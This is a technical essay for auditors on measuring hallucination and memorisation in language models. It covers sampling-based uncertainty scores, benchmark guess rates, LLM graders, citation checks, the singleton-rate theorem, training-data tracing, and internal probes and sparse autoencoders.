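When Kim and colleagues instructed the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confident errors that survived every condition fell from 36 to 4 per cent. Nearly all of the difference moved into the group with expressed doubt, which rose to 32 per cent. But a single expression of doubt is enough to qualify for that group, so the result does not show that the models would reliably admit ignorance. Seven existing detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained. Both models are small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading assistants.

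### Token probabilities from the same answers

If an API returns log-probabilities, the auditor can get more out of the ten answers without asking anything else. A model may give the same wrong date every time and still have assigned a good deal of probability to another one. Pawar and colleagues proposed a score called TopK to measure this:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \operatorname{Var}(\bar\ell_1,\dots,\bar\ell_N)$$

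$H_i$ is the entropy over the leading candidates at each token, averaged across answer $i$. It is high when the model divided its probability among several candidates. $\bar\ell_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose, so the second term is large when the model was much more confident in some of its answers than in others.

They tested this and other methods on four models and seven sets of tasks. On about 200 finance and law questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.51 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, barely better than chance. TopK scored 0.75 and 0.72. A classifier trained on labelled examples, using both the token and meaning signals, scored up to 0.76 and 0.71. But on ambiguous trivia questions TopK did no better than semantic entropy, and on one reading-comprehension set with GPT-4.1-mini its AUC was 0.45, worse than chance.

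According to Pawar and colleagues, semantic entropy did badly because all ten answers often fell into a single group. This happened in 39 to 99 per cent of the wrong cases, depending on the task. Those figures probably overstate how often the models repeated themselves. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, instead of testing whether the answers implied each other. Two dates that differ only in the year can easily end up in the same group this way.

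Their results support this suspicion. For GPT-5.4's summaries of financial texts, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.49, but a measure that used the same similarities without sorting the answers into groups reached 0.75. For amounts read from handwritten cheques, the figures were 0.50 and 0.77. The answers must have differed in ways that the grouping discarded. When a single digit decides whether an answer is right, the auditor should compare the digits directly.

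Token probabilities also miss some wrong answers. Among the wrong cases where all the answers fell into one group, 21 to 56 per cent had a lower TopK score than the typical right case. An API may also return too few candidates for each token. GPT-5.4's returned only one, which makes the first term of the formula zero. On the finance questions, keeping three candidates instead of one raised the AUC of TopK from 0.62 to 0.72.

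The best temperature also depends on the questions. The combined classifier did best on the ambiguous trivia at temperature 0.5 and fell below chance at 1.2, but it did best at 1.2 on questions that required combining several facts. An auditor should choose the settings on a separate batch of questions and then keep them fixed.

### What each level of access adds

Some products allow neither repeated sampling nor access to log-probabilities, which leaves the auditor with a single answer. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, studied what a program can learn from that answer's embedding. An answer about protein folding to a question about gene editing stands out because its vocabulary belongs to a different subject. But a program that only compares embeddings has little chance of telling "Sydney" from "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, because both are the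 right kind of answer. Most invented names, dates and case titles are also the right kind of answer, so the method is of little use for finding them.

| What the auditor can see | Method | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Comparing its embedding with the question's | Finds terms from the wrong subject, but not a wrong name or date |
| About ten answers | Semantic entropy by counting | AUC of about 0.79 in the original experiments |
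| Ten answers and their log-probabilities | Semantic entropy weighted by probability | Almost nothing over counting |
| Log-probabilities of several candidates per token | TopK | From 0.51 to between 0.72 and 0.75 on finance questions, and little or nothing on some other tasks |
| The above, plus several hundred graded answers | A trained classifier | Between a small loss and a small gain over TopK on the finance questions |
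| Internal activity | A trained detector | 0.69 for a simple one in the original experiments, though Kim and colleagues found internal signals the best at detecting persistent errors |

These figures come from different models and questions, so only comparisons within one study are safe. I would spend a limited budget on rewording questions before negotiating for log-probabilities. Asking the original question ten times and each of ten rewordings once takes twenty queries, or 4,000 for a set of 200 questions. An auditor can do this with any API account, and the rewordings give some chance of exposing a false answer that the model repeats when asked the original question.

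### Error rate or guess rate

Once the auditor has graded the answers, which of two models ranks better can depend on the denominator. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Another answers 50 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. The first has the lower error rate across all 100 questions, 8 per cent against 10. But if the auditor counts only the questions each model did not answer correctly, the first gave a false answer to 80 per cent of them (8 of 10) and the second to 20 per cent (10 of 50).

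The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the second kind of measure in its benchmark of factual recall, whose questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

"Guess rate" would be a better name for this measure, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) describes as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. The first two figures below are from that article, and the others are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

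| Model | Effort setting | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all questions. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers more of the benchmark's questions correctly. Fable gets 79 per cent of the questions right and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable must answer about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is 57 per cent of the questions it did not get right, which is close to Astra's guess rate.

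The opposite mistake is to read a low guess rate as a low error rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon hallucinates at 4.2 per cent "on factual questions", but this is a share of only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Voss also says that Carbon got at least 45 per cent right, so it gave false answers to at most about 2.3 per cent of all the questions. The rate also varies with the effort setting, and Artificial Analysis lists it as 4 per cent on medium and 11 per cent on high.

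A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero but be useless. The third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis still has a good reason for penalising guesses. When it launched the benchmark, it argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

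The guess rate counts a false answer as a guess even if the model would repeat it under every wording of the question. The questions are harder than those most people ask, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the ones that most models could already answer. The benchmark tests recall, so it does not directly measure how often a product with a search tool misleads its users or how often a model invents a quotation.

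Companies may use "hallucination rate" to mean something else. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. Neither figure is comparable with the 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the number of answers that were right, partly right, wrong and declined, so that readers can work out whichever rate they need.

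### When another model does the grading

Few auditors can read thousands of answers, so they usually have a language model compare each one with the reference. This grader's mistakes distort the measured error rate most when the model under test makes few errors. Suppose the model gets 4 per cent of answers wrong, and the grader misjudges 5 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. In every hundred answers, the grader will catch 3.8 of the 4 wrong ones but also mark 4.8 right ones as wrong. The reported error rate will be 8.6 per cent, more than twice the true rate.

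If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, it is possible to correct for them. With $f$ the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and $m$ the share of wrong answers that it misses,

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

In the example this gives (0.086 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.04. But $f$ is hard to estimate precisely enough. If people regrade 200 right answers and find the grader failed 5 per cent of them, the margin of error is about three percentage points, nearly as large as the rate the auditor wants to measure. It is better to have people read every answer the grader marked wrong, 86 in a run of 1,000, and a random sample of the rest.

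A grader can also miss inventions because of its instructions. Pawar and colleagues told their grader, GPT-4.1, to accept extra details as long as the core of the answer was not wrong. That is sensible for measuring whether a model can answer the question, but it is a mistake when searching for invented material, because a correct name followed by a made-up date will pass. GPT-4.1 also gave no usable verdict in some cases, which left 154 of the 200 cheques and 171 of the 200 financial summaries. If the missing cases were unusually difficult, the results describe an easier set of tasks than the one the researchers chose.

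Models also make mistakes when grouping answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The grouping model treated these as different answers because the year does not imply the day, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer as a likely invention. The answer key can be wrong too, and Artificial Analysis revised "ambiguous or erroneous" questions in its latest version.

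Auditors sometimes test a grader on false answers they asked a model to write. Marín warns that such answers carry traces of the instruction, so a grader may learn to spot the traces instead of the errors. A false answer that a person gives from memory, or that a model gave without being asked for one, makes a fairer test.

### Invented citations

A citation is a good test case because an auditor can check whether the work exists, who wrote it, when and where it appeared, and what it contains. Invented citations also do damage. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and used eight made-up quotations. The tracker includes only cases that somebody caught, and a rate cannot be calculated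 without knowing how many filings used AI.

To measure how often a model invents sources, the auditor first needs a reliable index, such as a court's records or a newspaper's own archive. The test should cover well-known topics, obscure topics and some topics on which the index contains nothing. Obscure topics are included because models tend to invent rare facts more often. The auditor then asks for sources on each topic about ten times with the search tool off. Asking for exactly five references makes the model more likely to invent some to fill the list, so half of the prompts should say that fewer, or none, will do. The difference between the halves shows how many inventions come from the demand for a full list.

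Each citation then goes into one of four groups:

- The work exists, the details are right and it supports the claim.
- The work exists, but a detail such as the author or date is wrong.
- The work exists, but it does not support the claim or contain the quotation.
- The index has no such work.

People should check the last group by hand before calling anything invented, because a small spelling mistake can hide a real article from a search. An incomplete index is a bigger problem. A newspaper can say with some confidence that it never published an article, but a general web search cannot prove that nobody did.

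The claim-by-claim method that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies can help an auditor decide which citations to check first. The auditor asks several times who wrote the cited work and what year it appeared. If the names and years keep changing, the citation is suspect. However, a question that includes the title implies that the work exists, and the model may answer as if it does. The auditor should therefore include some titles known to be false. Citations with stable answers should still be checked against the index, since a model can attach the same wrong author to an article every time.

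The auditor should report both the share of citations that are invented and the share of documents that contain at least one invented citation. If 2 per cent of a model's citations are invented, independently of one another, a legal brief with fifteen citations has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one invented citation.

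## Checking answers against the training data

An auditor who has a model's training data can search it to find out whether it contains a text, and how many copies, instead of inferring this from the model's behaviour. The auditor can also count how often each fact appeared and check whether the model states it correctly, which shows how both recall and invention vary with that count. The model is most likely to reproduce word for word the texts that appeared hundreds of times, and its answers about facts that never appeared can only be guesses.

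### Facts that appear only once

Counts like these can also be used to predict errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on how often a base model gives false answers about *arbitrary facts*, meaning facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, but if it has learned to add, it can answer a sum it has never seen.

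The theorem builds on a method that Alan Turing devised, and I. J. Good published in 1953, for estimating how much is missing from a sample. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. To see why, take any bird out of the record and treat it as the next sighting. It is new compared with the other 999 only if its species was recorded once, which is true of 50 birds in 1,000.

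The *singleton rate* applies the same idea to training data. If the data contain $N$ examples, each a question with a response, and $S$ questions have an answer exactly once, then

$$\text{sr} = \frac{S}{N}$$

A response of "I don't know" does not count as an answer. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

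Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false when questions come up as often as they do in the training data. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which is picked at random, independently of the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors.

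Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20 per cent, and

$$\text{err} \ge 0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \approx 0.18 - \delta$$

Kalai and colleagues leave out the corrections and say that one should expect errors on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The corrections can be large when there are fewer statements. With one million statements instead of 100 million, the guaranteed minimum error rate drops below 8 per cent, and with fewer than about 330,000 the theorem gives no minimum.

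In the proof, the model's errors come from people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data, so the theorem does not claim that models get singletons wrong. The proof uses the number of singletons only to estimate how common the missing people are, just as the naturalist uses the number of rare birds to estimate how many species he has missed. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that remembers every date it has seen even once and picks dates at random for everyone else. In the example, its error rate would be at most 20.1 per cent, so no proof could raise the lower limit by much.

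### Why a calibrated model has to guess

The full proof is in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a date true if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The test set is half true statements and half random false ones. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the right date, so the classifier does no better than chance. These people account for a share of the test roughly equal to the singleton rate, so the classifier's overall error rate is at least about half the singleton rate. A more general theorem in the paper shows that a calibrated model outputs false statements at least about twice as often as the classifier makes mistakes, so its rate of false statements is at least about the singleton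 rate.

Calibration here refers only to $\delta$, the difference between the share of training responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 and the share of the model's own responses above that threshold. Ordinary training brings the two shares closer together, because if they differed, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions. An auditor with the training data and token probabilities can measure $\delta$ by sampling responses from the data and from the model.

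A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The theorem allows this because the program is so badly calibrated that $\delta$ cancels the lower limit on errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. An assistant can get below the singleton rate by declining more often than its training data would suggest, although it will also lose some right answers. In the *Nature* version, they tested a simple method in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent and its right answers from 71 to 61 per cent.

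The theorem also assumes that the model has only its training examples to draw on, so its limit does not apply to a product that looks the birthday up. A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests that a neural network may be a worse way to store references than a database.

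### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published in 2024. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records at a time, varying how often each record appeared. The models predicted each item in a record, such as the director or the year, from the item before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The rise was in the predicted direction but less steep, because calibration got worse at the same time. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.

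Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 made-up biographies. Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times at the end of training cut false statements from one model, T5-Small, by roughly 40 per cent. But the same repetition increased invention in two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to today's assistants. Those models improved only when the repetition came at the start of training, and then by just 8 to 10 per cent. Repetition also makes memorisation more likely, so a developer who reduces invention this way may increase regurgitation.

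A model can also get a fact wrong because it has no room to store it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that has seen every true statement of some kind and retains at most $R$ nats of information about each. If the model accepts all the true statements, it must also accept at least a share $e^{-R}$ of the false ones. With 3 nats per fact, or about 4.3 bits, that share is 5 per cent. The result applies to judging statements rather than writing them, and it assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Still, it means that an auditor who finds a fact in the training data cannot conclude that the model knows it.

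Two papers criticise the assumptions of the 2024 version. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the error term in one of its limits grows as the training set gets larger relative to the number of unseen statements, until the limit rules nothing out. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, when in science some are far more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons consistently made more correct proposals. In their theory, discoveries and falsehoods come from the same guesses, so if each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will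 produce one falsehood for every discovery.

An answer that appears nowhere in the training data may still be right, so the auditor also has to check it against an outside record before calling it invented.

### Citation counts and the recall of references

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4.1's training data, but a paper's citation count gives a rough idea of how often its details appear on the web. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) used citation counts to study both recall and invention. Niimi asked the model to list five recent papers on each of twenty computing topics, without a search tool, and to leave blank any detail it was unsure of. Niimi then checked all 100 entries in Google Scholar, which covers preprints and technical reports as well as journals. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described real papers but got some details wrong, and 17 described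 papers that did not exist.

For the real papers, Niimi measured how similar the generated record was to the true one. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). On a fitted curve, the shift from invention to recall began at about 90 citations. Near-verbatim recall began at 1,248 citations, the lowest count among the almost perfect records. The paper with that count was on tabular data, and GPT-4.1 got its four authors, volume and page numbers right.

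Niimi describes records above this level as nearly verbatim, but several of the study's examples are not. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, publication, pages and final author for a paper on retrieval-augmented generation with more than 12,000 citations. It also gave a paper by Ian Goodfellow with 19,612 citations a title that sounded like a survey article, apparently because several well-known papers have similar names. In this small sample, perfect recall seems to require at least 1,248 citations, but that many citations does not guarantee it.

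Titles and first authors were often right even for papers with fairly few citations, but co-authors and journal names were seldom right for papers with fewer than about 1,000. Among the partly wrong records, the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. An auditor should therefore check the year even when the title and first author are correct.

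The study is weaker evidence about papers that do not exist, because these have no citation count. Niimi scored each record from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct). Records above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, and the rest averaged 0.725. The 17 invented papers presumably went into the lower group. If so, removing them raises that group's average to about 1.09, and most of the difference disappears.

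A better design would start from real papers, perhaps fifty with under 20 citations, fifty with 20 to 100, and so on. The auditor would give the model each title, ask for the other details, and compare error rates between the groups. The citation counts should date from the end of the model's training data. Niimi counted citations in October 2025, but GPT-4.1's knowledge ends in June 2024, so the counts will overstate the model's exposure to some recent papers.

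### Tracing an answer to its documents

With open training data, a program can search for the answer's own wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in an average of 4.5 seconds per answer. This is possible because its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows, so the program can jump to the longest match much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It then works as follows:

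1. Find the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the passages least likely to match by chance, judging by their length and the rarity of their words. It keeps about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. Rank the documents by how much of their vocabulary they share with the prompt and the answer.

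A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model took them from the document shown. If a phrase appears in a thousand documents, the tool shows ten of them at random. In one example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the tool found one step, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, verbatim in the training data. A model that had learned the formula could have written the same line without having seen it. To establish whether a document caused the output, a researcher would have to retrain the model without that document and all its copies. *Influence functions* estimate each training example's effect on an output without retraining, but they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

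A match also doesn't prove that the answer is true. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as supporting evidence, and an invented answer can be made largely of genuine pieces. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 about a marketing technique, it cited a 2010 article that does not exist. Some of the authors' names came from one real paper, the start of the title came from another, and the journal was real too. Searching for each piece separately would find a match, so the auditor has to look for a single document that contains them all.

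Rewording causes the opposite problem, in which the search misses a source that the model did use. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with variables and functions renamed. Each new name breaks the match. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

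Rewording also distorts counts of facts. If twenty articles give the same birthday in twenty different ways, an exact search for one wording finds it once, and the auditor will wrongly record the fact as a singleton. Copies inflate the counts. If thirty websites reprint one obituary, it counts as thirty statements, although the Good-Turing estimate assumes that examples are drawn independently. Small differences in capitals or punctuation can also hide copies, as they did in the search of web text for passages from 81 books.

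The auditor should therefore search for the person's name near the date in any common format, read a sample of the results, and group documents that are nearly identical. The number of statements is worth reporting both before and after grouping. The count before grouping is the better guide to memorisation, since the model trained on every copy, and the count after grouping shows how many separate sources there were.

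### When the training data are secret

If a company will not share its training data, it may still agree to run the auditor's searches and return the counts. If it does not, the auditor needs a substitute for those counts. Citation counts work for academic papers if the papers all come from one field, since citation habits differ between fields. For people, events and court cases, an open collection of web text such as OLMo's is probably the best choice, because commercial models also learn from the public web. It will be a poor guide to material that a company licensed or bought, such as a newspaper's paid archive.

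An open collection used as a substitute can rank facts from rare to common, but it cannot show how many times the company's secret dataset contained any of them. A count of zero in the open collection is not evidence that the company's data lacked the fact. The auditor can test whether the ranking is useful by grouping questions by how often their facts appear in the open collection and checking whether the error rate falls as the facts become more common. If it does, the auditor can concentrate on the rarest facts, where the model is most likely to invent.

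The auditor cannot estimate singleton rates from a substitute collection, because they depend on the collection's size. A fact with ten mentions in the full data has a 39 per cent chance of appearing exactly once in a random tenth of the data, and a 35 per cent chance of not appearing. A smaller collection will usually make facts look rarer than they are in the full data, and the theorem would then predict too many errors. The auditor also cannot measure $\delta$ without real training examples.

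The Good-Turing estimate itself is still usable because it works on any sample, including a sample of the model's answers. Uzunoglu and colleagues use it this way to estimate how much of a model's novel output is arbitrary guesswork. If a model answers one question 100 times and 30 of the answers occur only once, the chance that its next answer will be new is about 30 per cent. The method needs only an ordinary API account. Like semantic entropy, it misses a false answer that the model gives every time.

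## What the inside of the network shows

If a model gives the same false answer every time, its outputs alone give an auditor no sign that anything is wrong. An auditor who has the weights can also record the network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads and writes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this *white-box access*, as opposed to *black-box access*, which allows only prompts and outputs. They argue that white-box access gives stronger assurance about what a model has learned. The argument is partly right for memorised and invented output. Internal activity can show which words in an answer are suspect, but the auditor still has to prompt the model and check its answers to learn what the activity means.

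### Tools for reading internal activity

At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The simplest way to use hidden states is to train a classifier, usually called a *probe*, on them. The auditor collects answers already known to be true or false, records the hidden state for each, and fits a weighted sum of its numbers that separates the true answers from the false ones.

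Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used a very simple version that needs only about 50 questions, each with a right answer and several wrong ones. For each question they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right one, and then averaged the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(h_i^{\text{right}} - \bar h_i^{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

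A new answer with hidden state $h$ gets the score $d \cdot h$, which is high if $h$ lies in the same direction as the hidden states of right answers. With Gemma 2 2B, picking the answer with the highest score was right on 66.5 per cent of multiple-choice science questions, against 44.4 per cent for picking the answer with the highest log-probability. A direction can be consistent from question to question without detecting right answers. When Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the hidden state for no answer at all, the resulting direction was far more consistent, but it picked the right answer only 27.6 per cent of the time, because it mostly detected that an answer was present.

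A probe finds only the distinction it was trained on. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks hidden states into parts without being told what to look for. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each pattern $d_j$ is a *feature*, $a_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate copies and the number of features in use, so most strengths are zero at any one time. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "unfamiliar person". The name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

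Probes and features show only that some activity correlates with a certain kind of output. To find out whether the model uses that activity, a researcher changes it and sees how the answer changes, if at all. Researchers can strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the hidden state, a method called *steering*. They can also copy in a hidden state from another prompt, or block the flow of information from one word to a later one.

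### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for a signal that a model recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

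Ferrando and colleagues found features that worked across all four subjects. One responded to known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, they used 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The features for unknown names were active more often, as expected.

Steering showed that these features affect the answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also needed a change about twice the size of the hidden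 state, so the experiment does not show how much the features matter at their normal strength.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how a similar mechanism works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with no chat formatting, the model continued with "pickleball". When asked the same thing as a chat question, it replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default, and the model answers "Basketball". Batkin's name does not activate them, so the default features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

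This explains one way that models invent answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, although the model evidently could not recall one of his papers. Weakening those features enough made it decline to answer. A model can see a name often enough in training that it no longer refuses, without learning the fact the user wants.

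The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activity. *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the method, explains that researchers trace the steps in a "replacement model", which substitutes more readable components for parts of the original. A step found there may work slightly differently in the original model, so the interventions are the better evidence.

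### Detectors that flag invented names

A recognised name is only a rough guide to whether an answer is true. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. The researchers asked models for long, detailed answers on topics such as science, biography and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with a web search tool, then marked each name or date as supported or not. The probe reads each token's hidden state near the end of the network, and a name's score is the highest score among its tokens.

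The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. The second version of the probe adds small trainable parts to the earlier layers. The last column gives the share of errors this version caught at a threshold that also flagged 10 per cent of correct items.

| Test | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, probe | AUC, probe with added parts | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
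| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The detector was not trained on the medical and mathematics tests, so it works on at least some new subjects. It is accurate enough for choosing which names a person should check first, but not for use alone. If an answer set contains 1,000 names, 100 of them invented, the detector for long answers catches 72 of the invented names at this threshold but also flags 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings are false.

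The added parts change the model, so an auditor who wants to know how often the original model invents names should collect its answers first and then run them through a modified copy.

The labels are another weakness. A person who rechecked 50 names agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of them. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, Claude missed about a fifth of the errors and flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged names. When Claude answered "insufficient information", Obeso and colleagues counted the name as invented. Some of those names were probably genuine but obscure, so the probe may have learned partly to detect obscurity.

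Obeso and colleagues found that detectors trained on one open model worked nearly as well on text from another, usually within 0.04 AUC. An auditor who cannot get a company's weights could therefore run a commercial assistant's answers through an open model with a detector attached. But every detector did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because they stated true facts that the smaller ones had not learned. The researchers tested only five open models, and the method may well be less accurate on the leading commercial systems.

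### Recall is not truth

A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago", because the two names appear together so often in its training data. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal signals can catch this kind of mistake. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then blocked the flow of information from the person or thing named in each question. They called a wrong answer *associated* if the blocking changed the model's prediction by more than it did on average for right answers. They called the rest *unassociated*, since the model had made little use of the name.

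For Llama, existing detection methods had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones, the low end being no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false. After Llama was trained to decline questions that produce unassociated errors, it declined 82 per cent of such questions, but the figure for associated errors was only 33 per cent.

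The researchers classed errors as associated if they relied heavily on the name, which guarantees some of their resemblance to right answers. But associated errors also behaved like correct recall when the researchers disrupted the hidden states in other places. The sorting does not guarantee the detectors' failure either.

An overall score can conceal this weakness. About 16 per cent of Llama's errors were associated. If a detector scores 0.60 on those and 0.90 on the rest, its overall AUC is

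$$0.16 \times 0.60 + 0.84 \times 0.90 = 0.85$$

which looks respectable. Associated errors are also more common for the subjects people are most likely to ask about. They made up about 1 per cent of the wrong answers for the least popular subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, and 29 per cent for the most popular. A newspaper checking what a model says about politicians should therefore test its detector separately on famous names. The detector that Obeso and colleagues built has a related gap, since a sentence can connect two real names in a false way without containing an invented one.

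### Looking for a memorised passage

Researchers have also searched for the parts of a network that hold a memorised text. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found that memorised paragraphs involve many layers and components, but that the weights in the lower layers influence them most. One *attention head*, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, seemed especially involved and focused on rare words. Changing a few distinctive words early in the prompt was often enough to spoil the whole continuation. Eichin and colleagues also found the lower layers most involved in the Pythia models. But *Guess or Recall?* cites work in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation too.

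These results need not conflict. If a passage depends on many parts of the network, damage to any of them may stop the model reciting it, so a successful intervention does not show where the passage is stored. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) supports this reading. Removing attention heads cut recitation by 44 to 94 per cent in three models, and removing different sets of heads also reduced it.

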